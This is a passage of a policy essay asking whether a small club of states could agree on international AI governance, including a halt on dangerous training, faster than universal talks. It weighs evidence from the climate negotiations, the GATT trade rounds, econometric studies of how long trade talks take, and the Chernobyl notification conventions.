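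An AI council would also need a different idea of who is vulnerable. Ryan would give the states most exposed to biological and cyber risk a central part in setting standards for testing and reporting. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) proposes a group of 16 for advanced AI and warns against creating a sense of exclusion, but its suggested list contains no country from Africa or Latin America. The proposal does ask for poorer countries' views, but consultation would give them less influence than Eckersley's three seats.

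### Emergency rules, expiry dates and late entry

Founders who cannot wait for wide participation might argue that an emergency justifies going ahead. Buchanan and Keohane normally ask that an institution avoid serious injustice, provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and live up to its own goals and procedures. They allow that an institution failing one or two of these tests might reasonably count as legitimate if there is no feasible alternative, the prospect without any institution is grim enough, and the institution has the resources and political will to correct its faults.

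Supporters of a fast AI club already argue that universal talks are too slow and that an unchecked race to superintelligence is grim enough to justify a club. Both points are contestable. It is harder for supporters to show that the club would correct its faults, since founders can promise in an emergency to include others later and then find that they like running things alone.

An expiry date would make that promise more believable. The founders could, for example, adopt a three-year halt that would lapse unless members renewed it. Buchanan and Keohane mention periodic reaffirmation of treaties as one way to check that states still consent. Renewal would also give legislatures a chance to debate what their leaders had signed in a hurry.

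An expiry date would help countries outside the Executive Council only if renewal required some of their votes. The thirty-day limit on emergency changes in MIRI's draft protects the two founding governments from the director of the technical body, but it does nothing for those countries. If renewal did require their votes, the wider negotiation would still have to happen, but it could take place while the first agreement was in force.

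An expiry date can also undermine the halt. Developers could stockpile chips and prepare training runs for the day after it ends. If every member has to agree to an extension, any one of them can end the halt by doing nothing. If the halt continues unless members vote to stop it, the founders can keep an emergency rule for as long as they like. A short first term followed by a longer one that needs wider consent might be a reasonable compromise, but governments would have to start negotiating the second term almost as soon as the first began.

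The other common answer is to let countries join later, known as accession. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that the main AI initiatives grow out of restricted groups but remain open to interested nonmembers. Open membership removes the complaint that a club is permanently closed, but newcomers still have no part in the original choices. A country that joins five years later may find that the founders have already decided who can build advanced AI.

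Joining a club also doesn't always mean consenting to its rules. Buchanan and Keohane observe that a weak democracy hardly joins the World Trade Organization voluntarily when staying out would do it so much harm. The same would be true of a country that joined an AI club to escape sanctions or to keep buying chips. Its membership might give inspectors access to its data centers, which would help verification, but its next government could still see the rules as imposed by others. The founders could reduce that risk by letting new members renegotiate some of the terms, such as how the club shares the benefits of AI, while keeping the limits on dangerous training runs.

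## The reply that conflicting interests, not numbers, slowed the climate talks

Critics who worry about legitimacy mostly accept that a club would finish its talks sooner. Other critics doubt this, and argue that the climate talks would have been about as slow if the large emitters had held them alone, with the interests they had at the time.

This claim can be true even if the number of countries caused some delay. It would be false if the large emitters, arguing over the same costs, would have finished many years earlier without the other countries. Nobody can test that directly, but the record includes a quick negotiation among nearly all states, a failed one among 17 large economies, and two countries that could not settle their differences in 2009 but made a deal in 2014.

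### Why the same interests would produce the same deadlock

Negotiators can reach a deal only if every government they need prefers it to no deal. A smaller group may find such a deal sooner, but only if one exists. Falkner argues that when the great powers' interests are too far apart and domestic support for strong action is too weak, changing the bargaining process will not overcome the problem. He thinks this is especially true of distributional conflict, or disagreement over who bears the costs of an agreement and who gets the gains.

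Falkner thinks governments had an easier task in the early trade rounds, which supporters of clubs often cite, than in the climate talks. A country that cut its tariffs got better access to its partners' markets within a few years, and countries outside the pact did not automatically get the same access. In the climate talks, governments mostly had to divide up costs. A country pays for its emission cuts soon, while the benefits come much later and go to everyone. A club of the major emitters would have to divide up the same costs, and leaving out reluctant emitters would reduce its effect on global emissions.

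A club could also try to change what governments want by offering benefits to members, paying reluctant countries or penalizing outsiders. Falkner doubts that any of these would win over a large emitter. The main barriers to cleaner technology are domestic. The Asia-Pacific Partnership, a club for sharing such technology, closed after five years with little visible effect on emissions. Rich countries are unlikely to pay for large emissions cuts in China or India, which compete with them economically. Trade penalties would probably meet the same resistance as the European Union's airline scheme. Falkner still thinks clubs could help leaders explore a compromise before taking it to the UN.

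*Exclusive Approaches to Climate Governance* (2014), a study of forums outside the UN talks, also concluded that clever design alone could not remove the underlying conflict. Exclusive forums had existed for years without proving more effective than those talks.

### 1991–1992: more than 140 states in fifteen months

Large numbers are not enough to make talks slow. More than 140 states took part in negotiating the climate convention, and they finished in fifteen months. The earlier UN talks on the law of the sea, which were also open to every state, took about a decade.

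The participants disagreed from the start. According to the UN Audiovisual Library of International Law, most rich countries favored an agreement to reduce emissions, but the United States refused any obligation to cut its own. Developing countries insisted that the treaty must not hold back their economies, but they were divided too. Oil exporters feared losing revenue, and small island states feared the rising sea. IISD, which publishes a daily bulletin on UN environmental talks, lists binding targets, finance and technology transfer among the disputes.

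The number of countries did slow the talks somewhat. The first session lasted two weeks and produced agreement only on procedure. But the hardest dispute was between the United States and the European governments that wanted targets and deadlines. In an oral history published by ADST, an association that records diplomats' memories, the American negotiator Robert Reinstein recalled that countries such as Norway and Japan would back the United States but say nothing publicly.

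The deadlock ended when the other governments gave way. Multinational Monitor (1992), a magazine critical of large corporations, reported that these governments dropped their plan for specific targets after President George H. W. Bush threatened to stay away from the Rio summit. According to *UNFCCC text agreed. World basically doomed*, a post on the climate history blog All Our Yesterdays, the British environment minister Michael Howard flew over to settle the wording with the Americans.

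Careful wording helped negotiators reach agreement. Under the convention, developed countries would limit their emissions with the "aim" of returning them to 1990 levels, and Reinstein remembered a tortured debate in Washington over that one word. It meant a British minister could tell the UK Parliament that the convention set targets that all developed countries "will aim to achieve," while Americans could say they had accepted no binding target.

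These talks left out binding cuts, the most expensive question, so their speed doesn't show that 140 states could have agreed on cuts just as fast. A smaller group might also have struggled to agree on them, because any club of large emitters would have included the United States.

### 1995–2005: who had to cut

In Berlin in 1995, governments returned to the question they had put off in 1992. They agreed that a new treaty would set binding targets for developed countries and no new commitments for developing ones. The US Senate rejected this division in a nonbinding resolution that said developing countries should accept limits too, according to *History of UN Climate Talks* by C2ES, an American climate policy group.

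American negotiators won a different concession at Kyoto. Largely at their insistence, the protocol let developed countries meet their targets partly through market mechanisms, such as buying emission reductions made elsewhere. That was enough for countries to agree on a text, but it did not resolve the Senate's complaint.

The next deadlock was over how to apply the protocol. According to UNFCCC's timeline, talks at The Hague broke down in November 2000, and governments reached the Bonn Agreements in July 2001. A central dispute at The Hague was how much credit countries could claim for carbon absorbed by their forests. The United States wanted to allow more credit than the European Union did. The United States renounced the protocol between the two meetings.

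Only the United States had left a negotiation of well over a hundred parties, and the rest settled the main issues within eight months of the collapse. The European Union also made concessions on forests, so the American exit was not the only reason they agreed. Still, the episode fits Falkner's account, since agreement became easier when a reluctant power left, but the deal then covered far fewer emissions.

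Russia also caused much of the delay before the protocol took effect. The protocol needed ratification by developed countries that together had produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36 percent and Russia for about 17, so without the United States, the others needed Russia to reach the threshold. The European Union and Japan ratified in 2002, but Russia did not until November 2004, and a club with the same threshold would have waited just as long.

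### 2009: seventeen economies at one table

By the late 2000s, emissions from China and other large developing countries had grown so much that rich countries wanted them to share the burden of cutting emissions. The developing countries replied that rich states had caused most of the problem and should cut first. Both sides belonged to the 17-member Major Economies Forum. The White House's *Declaration of the Leaders* (2009) lists the United States, China, India, Russia, Japan and Brazil among the forum's members.

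Their meeting at L'Aquila, Italy, in July 2009 is probably the closest the climate talks came to a test of Naím's "magic number." The day before, RFE/RL reported, the eight leading industrial powers of the G8 had endorsed a goal of halving global emissions by 2050, but the larger forum could not agree on it. According to a source in *Major Nations Drop Goal of Halving C02 by 2050*, a Reuters report carried by the Society of Environmental Journalists, the talks broke down overnight because China and India opposed any mention of the target. They first wanted rich countries to commit to deep cuts by 2020 and to plan short-term finance for countries facing floods, heat waves and rising seas.

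The two countries cared about a target 41 years away because any global target would have implied a rough limit on developing countries' emissions before rich countries had promised anything for the next decade. Suppose rich countries and developing countries each produce 50 of the world's 100 units of emissions, and the world agrees to halve the total. If rich countries cut by 80 percent, they will still emit 10 units. That leaves 40 for the developing countries, which would have to cut by 20 percent while their economies grew.

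Agence Europe's *EU speaks of beneficial but insufficient breakthrough by Major Economies Forum* (2009) reported that the forum did accept that warming should stay below 2°C. The leaders could agree on this limit because it did not assign emissions cuts to any country.

L'Aquila is good evidence that a group of seventeen can get stuck on the same dispute as a group of 190, but it isn't a perfect test. The forum was for discussion and had no mandate to write a treaty. Its members also knew the Copenhagen conference was five months away, which gave them a reason to save their concessions for it. A club with no larger conference ahead might have tried harder to agree.

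The Copenhagen summit is weak evidence for clubs. In Falkner's view, the leaders there could agree on their accord because they avoided deciding how to divide the emissions cuts.

### 2014–2015: the United States and China, then Paris

An article from L'Aquila on the site of the American broadcaster PRI (2017) had predicted that a climate deal would depend more on closed-door decisions in the United States and China. In November 2014, after months of private talks, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their countries' climate plans together in Beijing. The United States intended to cut its emissions 26 to 28 percent below 2005 levels by 2025. China planned for its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030 and for about 20 percent of its energy to come from non-fossil sources by then. Governments adopted the Paris Agreement thirteen months after the announcement.

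A supporter of clubs can reasonably claim this as a success. The two largest emitters privately settled an issue that the UN talks had struggled with for years. Their announcement said that countries' responsibilities should be seen "in light of different national circumstances." The UN conference in Lima used that wording a month later, and it is now in the Paris Agreement.

But the same two governments could also have talked privately in 2009, so the size of the group does not explain why they succeeded in 2014 and not before. Their interests had changed in the meantime. Smog had become a political problem for China's leaders, and burning less coal would help clear it. Wind and solar power had become cheaper. In the United States, cheap natural gas was replacing coal, and Obama's government had proposed limits on emissions from power plants.

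The two countries also faced an easier question, because neither had to accept a target chosen by the other and neither promise was legally binding. This approach came partly from the wider UN talks, where governments meeting in Warsaw in 2013 had already invited every country to prepare its own contribution.

Changed interests and an easier question probably made the announcement possible, and having only two parties in the talks helped the leaders use the opportunity. We can't tell from one case how much each factor contributed. If the same two governments had tried to divide a fixed amount of emissions between them, they might well have failed in 2014 too.

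The Paris conference let each country decide how much to do, which ended the old dispute over who must cut emissions. But the final draft said that developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets. American officials insisted on "should" because a binding target might have required Senate approval, and the secretariat corrected the text as a technical error. As in 1992, the other governments accepted weaker language to keep the United States in.

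### Conflict inside countries

Several of these delays began in domestic politics. In a 2020 article, *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued that domestic distributional conflict explains climate politics better than free-riding, in which each country leaves the costs to others and still enjoys the benefits. A climate policy creates winners and losers within a country, and the government's position depends on which side has more power.

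Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, write that Aklin and Mildenberger's case rests on two predictions. If fear of free-riding drove climate policy, governments should respond to each other's cuts with their own, and do nothing without a formal agreement to restrain free-riders. Aklin and Mildenberger reviewed what states had done and found support for neither.

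Kennard and Schnakenberg object that the standard theory makes neither of them. The theory allows some action without an agreement. Suppose it costs $20 to avoid a ton of emissions that would do $100 of damage worldwide. A country that would suffer 10 percent of the damage saves only $10 by acting, so it leaves the cuts to others, but one that would suffer 30 percent saves $30 and acts without a treaty. Under the theory, countries also have little reason to match each other's cuts, because each further ton avoided may be worth less once others have prevented the worst damage.

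If this objection is right, the 2020 article's evidence cannot show that free-riding is unimportant. It doesn't show that free-riding caused the delays, either. In *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) answered that supporters of the free-riding account still lack evidence for it.

Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022) propose a more direct test in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*. Their model implies that if free-riding were the main reason for weak climate policies, a country's size should make a pronounced difference to its policies. The example above suggests why. A large country suffers more of the damage from its own emissions, so it gains more by cutting them. The long American resistance to binding targets does not fit that prediction well, but one country is far too little evidence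 to reject it.

The case for clubs depends partly on which explanation is right. If free-riding is the main obstacle, a small group could help, because its members can watch each other and penalize those who do too little. But if the main obstacle is opposition from a coal region or an industry that stands to lose, a small group will face much the same opposition as a large one. Some evidence fits both explanations. In its resolution before Kyoto, the Senate sought to protect American industries from costs and also objected that other countries would get away with doing nothing.

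### Why numbers still matter

Numbers and conflicting interests are hard to separate, because every new participant brings its own interests. At L'Aquila, the G8 accepted the 2050 target and the group of seventeen did not. The larger group failed to agree because it included China and India, whose consent a serious climate agreement needed. A supporter of clubs could attribute the failure to the group's size, but the target would probably have survived if the additional members had been rich countries with similar economies.

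A consensus rule makes each additional interest a greater obstacle to a strong text. Suppose every state has a limit between 0 and 100 on how strong a text it will accept, and that these limits fall randomly and evenly across the range. Under consensus, the text can be only as strong as the lowest limit. With *n* states, the expected lowest limit is 100/(*n* + 1), which is about 33 for two states, 6 for 17 and 0.5 for 193.

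If a vote of seven-eighths of the 193 states were enough to adopt a text, its expected strength would be about 13, more than twice the figure for 17 states under consensus. On these assumptions, a universal conference that votes would do better than a medium-sized club that requires consensus. The assumptions are crude, and they ignore the possibility that a state that lost the vote may refuse to ratify.

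The climate parties have failed to agree on a voting rule since the first conference under the convention, in 1995. The secretariat had drafted rules of procedure based on those of earlier treaties. Draft rule 42 would have let a two-thirds majority decide as a last resort. Depledge recounts that OPEC members, principally Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, objected because they wanted to be able to block a stronger treaty. Lobbyists with links to the fossil fuel industry advised them and passed them notes during the meetings.

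A dispute over money, as well as resistance from oil exporters, kept governments from agreeing on a voting rule. Donor countries, especially the United States and France, wanted decisions about money to require consensus, while developing countries wanted to vote on them. OPEC then proposed a three-quarters majority for all decisions, including those on finance, a proposal donors were certain to reject. The convention requires governments to adopt the rules of procedure by consensus, so opponents of voting could block a voting rule by withholding their agreement.

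Governments decided to apply all the draft rules except rule 42, without formally adopting them. UNFCCC's 1996 edition prints rule 42 in bold type because it was the only one that did not apply. The arrangement has lasted, and Power Shift Africa's 2026 explainer, *What is Rule 16 of the UNFCCC?*, still calls the rules the draft rules of procedure.

In 2011, Papua New Guinea and Mexico tried another route, proposing to add a voting rule by amending the convention, which a three-quarters majority can do. Governments would have had to ratify the change one by one, which could have left some bound by the new rule and others not. The proposal never gained enough support, and governments have not discussed it since 2018.

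Depledge notes that governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement without a voting rule, but have weakened, postponed or abandoned countless decisions because a handful of states objected. *To reform climate COPs, we should start with the voting rules*, an opinion article in Climate Home News, argues that a seven-eighths voting rule would almost certainly have allowed much stronger language throughout the talks.

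This also weakens the lesson of 1992. The convention's negotiators could have adopted the text by a two-thirds vote. They never did, but the possibility may have discouraged states from blocking it. The first round of talks therefore differed from later ones in its procedure as well as in what was at stake.

In practice, though, some objections have counted more than others. When governments adopted the convention in 1992, a few countries, mainly OPEC members and Malaysia, waved their nameplates in protest, but the text passed anyway. In Paris in 2015, the conference president declared the agreement adopted without acknowledging Nicaragua's request to speak. The United States got the wording it wanted both times. Hovi and colleagues say the consensus rule lets whichever party wants an agreement least block it, though they allow that this power may belong only to the major parties.

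If only major parties can reliably block an agreement, the number of parties that matter is much smaller than 198, and most of them would also be in a club. The consensus rule probably made the climate talks somewhat slower and their texts weaker. A club would have avoided the objections of Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, neither of which belonged to the Major Economies Forum, but it would still have faced the disputes among the United States, Europe, China and India. Those disputes did more to determine what governments could agree on and when.

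### The same obstacle in AI

In March 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues blamed conflicting interests in the case of AI too, describing a "fundamental misalignment among the main players" that better-designed summits could not fix. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no incentive to constrain them through a treaty. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential training processes or to model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work.

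Middle powers such as the United Kingdom hope that AI will bring growth and are reluctant to burden it with rules. Many poorer countries depend on American or Chinese technology and care more about access than regulation. The companies have their own reasons to oppose transparency requirements and limits on what their models can do, and they have far more money than their regulators. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that the largest data center operators would spend $527 billion on new equipment and buildings in 2026, compared with €1 billion set aside to implement and enforce the European Union's AI Act.

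A club of the United States and China would remove some of these conflicts, including the disputes over access for poorer countries, but not the disagreement over inspections, which matters most for a halt. MIRI's draft agreement, for example, depends on monitoring that China, on this account, will not accept. The weakest part of the argument from speed is therefore the premise that a few states could agree in time, unless the two governments come to see their interests differently.

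Wilkinson and colleagues accept that the number of parties matters. They warn that the UN's consensus process could reduce an AI agreement to what the least willing country will accept. But they expect rapid progress only when the harm from inaction becomes too great for governments and companies to ignore, perhaps after a financial collapse or a loss of control over an AI system. They point to the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked.

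The policy writer Anton Leicht similarly argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that no large AI power has an incentive to offer terms that the others could accept. He compares this to the naval arms race after the First World War, which stopped only in 1922, when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. The race had involved only a few naval powers from the start, so having few parties was not enough to stop it earlier.

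Leicht also argues that speed matters even if interests are the main obstacle, because governments keep changing their minds about what AI is for and how dangerous it is. Each change can undo compromises already made. The European Union's AI Act began as technical consumer regulation and nearly failed when political leaders realized how important AI had become. If talks take years, negotiators may settle one dispute only to find that their governments now care about another. A smaller group that finished sooner would face less of this risk, provided its members wanted a deal.

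The number of negotiators could therefore matter most just after a crisis, when the leading powers finally want an agreement but may not want it for long. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that such opportunities pass as attention moves on, and they recommend preparing treaty texts in advance so that governments can adopt them quickly. A few powers could then make the urgent decisions using texts that a much larger group had helped write.

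## Whether fewer negotiators reach agreement faster

Even if conflicting interests were the main reason the climate talks were slow, the extra negotiators may still have added years. We can't tell how many from a few rounds, because the number of countries, the questions and the politics all changed from one round to the next. Trade has a longer record, since governments have negotiated broadly similar agreements since 1947, in groups ranging from two countries to more than 150.

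### The world trade rounds

Members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade negotiated in rounds, each meant to end in a deal among all the participants. In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, Moser and Rose (2012) list the number of countries in each round and its length. The last column below shows average tariff cuts on industrial goods, taken from a summary they wrote for VoxEU. Up to the Dillon Round, these cuts cover only the United States.

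| Round | Participants | Months | Average tariff cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 1947 | 23 | 6 | 26% |
| Annecy, 1949 | 13 | 4 | 3% |
| Torquay, 1950–1951 | 38 | 7 | 4% |
| Geneva II, 1955–1956 | 26 | 16 | 3% |
| Dillon, 1960–1962 | 26 | 22 | 4% |
| Kennedy, 1964–1967 | 62 | 37 | 37% |
| Tokyo, 1973–1979 | 102 | 74 | 33% |
| Uruguay, 1986–1994 | 123 | 91 | 38% |
| Doha, from 2001 | 153 | Over 123, unfinished in 2012 | None by 2012 |

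The first GATT round took six months with 23 participants, and the Uruguay Round took 91 months with 123. From the Dillon Round onward, rounds grew longer as the number of participants rose. Moser and Rose describe this pattern as consistent, but the earlier rounds don't fit it. Torquay took seven months with 38 countries, while the Dillon Round took 22 months with 26. Geneva II also had 26 participants and was six months shorter than the Dillon Round.

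Some of these figures depend on how historians date the rounds and count the participants. VoxEU's table gives the Dillon Round only ten months and 40 members, counting everyone who belonged to the trade pact when the round ended. On those figures, Geneva II is the exception, since its 35 members took 16 months.

Later rounds also covered more subjects. In *The Politics of Expertise*, Kennard (2017) notes that governments added services, such as banking, to the Uruguay Round agenda despite early skepticism. Kennard argues that negotiators of economic agreements are often unsure how a rule will change what governments and companies do, so gathering information is a key part of their work. A new subject gives even a small group of negotiators more to find out.

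The larger rounds also achieved more than most of the small ones, so short negotiations are not necessarily efficient. Geneva II cut tariffs by about 2 percent for each year of talks, while the Kennedy Round, with roughly twice as many members, cut them by almost 11 percent a year. The comparison is rough because the Geneva II figure covers only American tariffs.

The number of participants and the size of the agenda grew together, and governments have completed only eight rounds, so the table cannot show how much each factor slowed the talks. Moser and Rose acknowledge that generalizing from so few cases is risky.

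### Eighty-eight regional trade agreements

Moser and Rose studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. They searched news reports for the dates when governments announced each negotiation and each deal. The average gap was 28 months.

They analyzed the gaps with a hazard model. The hazard is the chance that talks conclude at a given moment if they are still open, so a lower hazard means longer talks. Leaving out two economic factors, their main model is:

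*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(−0.642 ln *n* − 0.687*r*)

Here *h*₀(*t*) is a baseline that can rise or fall as the talks go on, *n* is the number of parties, and *r* is 1 if the parties come from more than one region of the world and 0 if they don't.

Because the model uses the logarithm of *n*, doubling the number of parties multiplies the hazard by 2 to the power −0.642, or about 0.64, whether a group grows from two to four or from 20 to 40. Going from two parties to 20 multiplies it by about 0.23. Including more than one region multiplies it by about 0.50.

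Suppose two neighboring countries have a 5 percent chance of concluding their talks in any given month. The starting figure is made up, and real chances change as talks go on, but the example shows the size of the estimated effects.

| Parties | Chance of a deal each month | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Two, same region | 5% | 20 months |
| Two, different regions | 2.5% | 40 months |
| 20, same region | 1.1% | 88 months |
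| 20, different regions | 0.6% | 174 months |

On these estimates, two countries would reach agreement much faster than 20. But drawing the parties from different regions slows talks about as much as tripling their number, so the United States and China would need about as long as six countries from the same region. Moser and Rose treat regional diversity as a sign of how complicated the talks are, which fits the argument that delay comes from differences between the parties as well as from their number.

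The estimate for the number of parties is fairly uncertain, so doubling the parties could plausibly multiply the hazard by anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.76. The effect also lost statistical significance when Moser and Rose controlled together for whether the talks involved an existing trade bloc, the European Union or the United States. The estimate shrank only to −0.504, but its margin of error almost tripled, perhaps because many of the larger negotiations involved a bloc.

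It is also unclear whether every added party slows the talks or whether the main difference is between two parties and more than two. When Moser and Rose replaced the number of parties with a distinction between two-party talks and all others, two-party talks reached agreement at about 2.8 times the rate of the others. When they included both measures in one model, neither effect was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Their results therefore support negotiation between the United States and China alone more clearly than they support choosing 20 states over 60.

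Richer countries and countries more open to trade also finished sooner. The parties' populations, the gaps between their incomes and the amount they already traded with each other made no measurable difference.

### Ambition and starting positions

In *Seal the Deal?*, Lechner and Wüthrich (2016) tried to measure what governments disagreed about as well as how many of them took part. They collected data on 198 trade negotiations since 1990, which had a median length of just over 645 days. They compared the agreements on 152 features, such as whether a treaty opened a particular service industry to foreign companies.

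Lechner and Wüthrich used countries' earlier treaties to measure how far apart their starting positions were. The difference between two countries was 0 if they had accepted exactly the same commitments and 1 if their treaties were completely dissimilar. The average was 0.62. Lechner and Wüthrich also measured the ambition of each new agreement as the share of its features that went beyond its members' existing commitments. The average was 0.14.

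In the 2018 version of the study, both measures mattered. Countries with completely dissimilar starting positions negotiated 145 days longer than countries with an average difference. Among democracies, a rise of 0.1 in ambition added 279 days. For other groups of countries, ambition had no clear effect, so the result gives little guidance about talks between the United States and China.

The finding on ambition seems more robust than the one on starting positions. In the 2016 draft, which used the same 198 negotiations, the effect of starting positions on the length of talks was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but ambition did slow democracies. Lechner and Wüthrich suggest that voters cannot easily predict how an unfamiliar commitment will affect them, so elected leaders bargain for exceptions or refuse to give up control over sensitive policies.

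Negotiations between two parties can vary greatly in length. India and Sri Lanka concluded their agreement in 26 days, while Australia and South Korea took 5,072 days, almost 14 years, to sign theirs. The Australian and Korean treaty was among the most ambitious in the data, requiring new commitments on as many as 80 percent of the features in investment, government purchasing and product standards.

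Lechner and Wüthrich also report that talks with more members take longer, though the effect is smaller than the one Moser and Rose found. In the 2016 draft, each additional member made talks about 2.2 percent longer, so going from two members to 20 would make them about 48 percent longer. Moser and Rose's estimate implies that the same change would make talks about 4.4 times as long, if talks still under way are equally likely to conclude at any time.

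The two studies use different formulas, which explains part of the gap. In Moser and Rose's model, a third party slows a two-party negotiation far more than a twenty-first party slows a group of 20. In Lechner and Wüthrich's model, every new member slows negotiation by the same percentage. Their model also accounts for how ambitious the agreement is and how strongly it would be enforced, and larger groups may differ from pairs in both respects. Both studies find that small groups are faster, but their estimates of the months saved are very different, and a supporter of clubs who relies on a particular number would have to choose between them.

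By the smaller estimate, adding a dozen members to a typical trade negotiation would delay it about as much as raising an agreement's ambition by 0.1 would delay a group of democracies. This comparison is approximate because it combines results from two versions of the study. But it suggests that a club can easily lose the time it saves by being small if its members attempt a more ambitious agreement, which Victor expected climate clubs to do.

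Escape clauses might save some of that time. In the draft, talks were shorter when the agreement let members suspend some of their commitments, for example by taxing unfairly cheap imports, and longer when it set strict conditions on doing so. An AI agreement could include such clauses, but a ban on dangerous training runs would achieve little if a member could suspend it whenever a rival seemed to be catching up.

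### How far the trade results apply

These studies count only negotiations that ended in a deal. If large groups fail more often than small ones, the results understate the disadvantage of large groups. The Doha Round, for example, would have been excluded even if it had been a regional negotiation, because it failed. But failed talks between two countries are missing too. The 28-month average covers only successful talks, so it can't be used to estimate the chance that a given pair of rivals will reach a deal.

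Countries also choose their trade partners. Lechner and Wüthrich found that pairs of countries with similar earlier treaties were more likely to open talks. Their model adjusts for this, but most of the small groups in the data were still governments that wanted to negotiate with each other, so they resemble a club of like-minded states more than a club of rivals.

Trade agreements also bring their members quick gains, as Falkner noted in comparing them with climate deals. A halt to AI development would require the leading countries to give up something valuable and trust that others had done the same. Two countries might take longer to agree to a halt than 20 would take to agree on tariffs.

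Negotiations among all 193 members of the United Nations lie outside the data as well. The largest agreement in Lechner and Wüthrich's study had 91 members, and the average had fewer than seven. Their estimate of 2.2 percent per member would make talks among 193 states about 66 times as long as talks between two, so a negotiation of median length would stretch to more than a century. That prediction is absurd, given that more than 140 states negotiated the 1992 climate convention in fifteen months. Moser and Rose's formula gives about 19 times, again assuming a constant hazard, but it has no better support at that size.

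Research beyond trade gives a less definite answer. *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli, 2011) examined 168 agreements and tested whether the number of parties affected how long talks lasted, but its abstract reports only an effect of who made the first proposal. When an intergovernmental organization made it, talks on security took longer and talks on other subjects took less time. An AI treaty could plausibly belong to either group.

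Governments' impatience may matter too. *The Duration of Multilateral Negotiations in the Council of the European Union* uses a computer simulation of negotiators who form coalitions. In the simulation, decisions take longer when there are more negotiators and when they are more patient. If leaders came to believe in short timelines, they might hurry in a large conference as well as in a small club. But they may be much slower to believe the forecasts than the people urging them to hurry.

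An agreement negotiated quickly can also take longer to ratify. Mölders (2015), in *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation*, found that trade agreements with longer negotiations tended to be ratified faster. Negotiators may have used the extra time to settle objections that would otherwise have come up in national legislatures. If so, slower ratification could cancel part of the time a club saves in its talks.

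### Sixty-two states after Chernobyl

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe, and the Soviet Union was slow to warn its neighbors. Five months later, governments adopted two conventions, one on giving early warning of nuclear accidents and the other on helping countries that suffer them.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) organized the talks after its governing board called for them on 21 May. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July and agreed on both texts by consensus on 15 August. This took 25 days, about as long as India and Sri Lanka needed for their trade agreement. The group included the United States, the Soviet Union and the three other recognized nuclear powers.

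The agency's full membership adopted the conventions at a special session from 24 to 26 September, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The warning convention could enter into force thirty days after only three states had consented to it. It did so on 27 October 1986 and now has 136 parties, including four international organizations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. The Kyoto Protocol, which had a much higher threshold, took more than seven years to enter into force.

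Public alarm helped speed up the negotiations. Ireland's expert told the final meeting that the group had finished so quickly because Chernobyl had alerted governments to the danger. The special session in September also gave the experts a deadline. Lechner and Wüthrich cite bargaining experiments in which people agreed sooner when they had a formal deadline.

The experts also had earlier work to build on. In 1982 the IAEA had set up two groups to draft guidelines on exchanging information and helping other countries after an accident. Austria's expert recalled that turning these guidelines into binding conventions had taken considerable political will. The drafting took less than four weeks, but the technical preparation had begun four years earlier.

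The hardest dispute was over nuclear weapons. Many governments wanted the duty to give warning to cover accidents involving weapons and weapons tests. The American expert had instructions to oppose any mention of them, which changed only the day before the talks ended. The chairman and the head of one working group consulted the experts who had made proposals on the question and those from the nuclear powers. They then brought the full meeting a new article under which states "may" report accidents that the convention did not otherwise cover.

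Negotiators therefore held small private talks inside a large negotiation, and the other governments could still object to the result. Several did. Sweden accepted the article with great reluctance, and Italy reserved its position on which accidents the convention should cover, but neither blocked the text. Governments can sometimes get the privacy and simpler bargaining of a club without forming a separate one.

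The article also left the nuclear powers free to decide whether to report weapons accidents, and most of them promised to do so. The convention did cover military reactors as well as civilian ones, so the disaster overcame some of the Cold War tensions that Wilkinson and colleagues describe.

The remaining duties were modest. The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a country where an accident happens to immediately notify the IAEA and any states that may be affected, saying what happened, when and where. The country must then send information about the release, the weather and the protective measures it has taken. The duty applies only if radioactive material may cross a border and could be significant for safety in another country. Italy's expert complained that the country where the accident happened would judge whether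 both conditions were met.

The second convention, the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, is looser still, because each country decides whether it can provide the help that another requests, and on what terms. Neither convention created inspections, and Brazil's expert was pleased that neither had any financial implications. Austria's expert said the compromise was at a "comparatively low" level and wanted governments to take up compensation for victims next. But Sweden's expert pointed out that the duty to give warning was the first of its kind in a multilateral treaty.

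A similar AI convention might require governments to report serious failures or thefts of dangerous models that could harm other countries. Dozens of governments could perhaps agree on it within months of a disaster, especially if an international body already had draft rules. Wilkinson and colleagues find that governments respond best to a crisis when they can rely on existing institutions, technical experts and monitoring systems. A halt like the one in MIRI's draft agreement would require much more than reporting. The negotiators in Vienna finished in 25 days partly because they did not ask for inspections or binding limits on what the nuclear powers valued most.

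## Whether agreements made by a few states last and spread

The nuclear accident conventions could start with 62 states because they required little of any state. A more demanding agreement may have to start with fewer states. Critics of clubs expect outsiders to reject such an agreement or a later government to abandon it. Five well-known agreements began with a small group of negotiators, signatories or members, so their history can be used to test that prediction.

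The five famous cases can show how a small agreement spreads, but not how often this happens. They are not a fair sample, because people remember agreements that grew and forget clubs that faded. Hovi and colleagues cite a 2012 review in which Weischer and colleagues looked at 17 climate clubs and found little more than forums for political dialogue.

### The Copenhagen Accord

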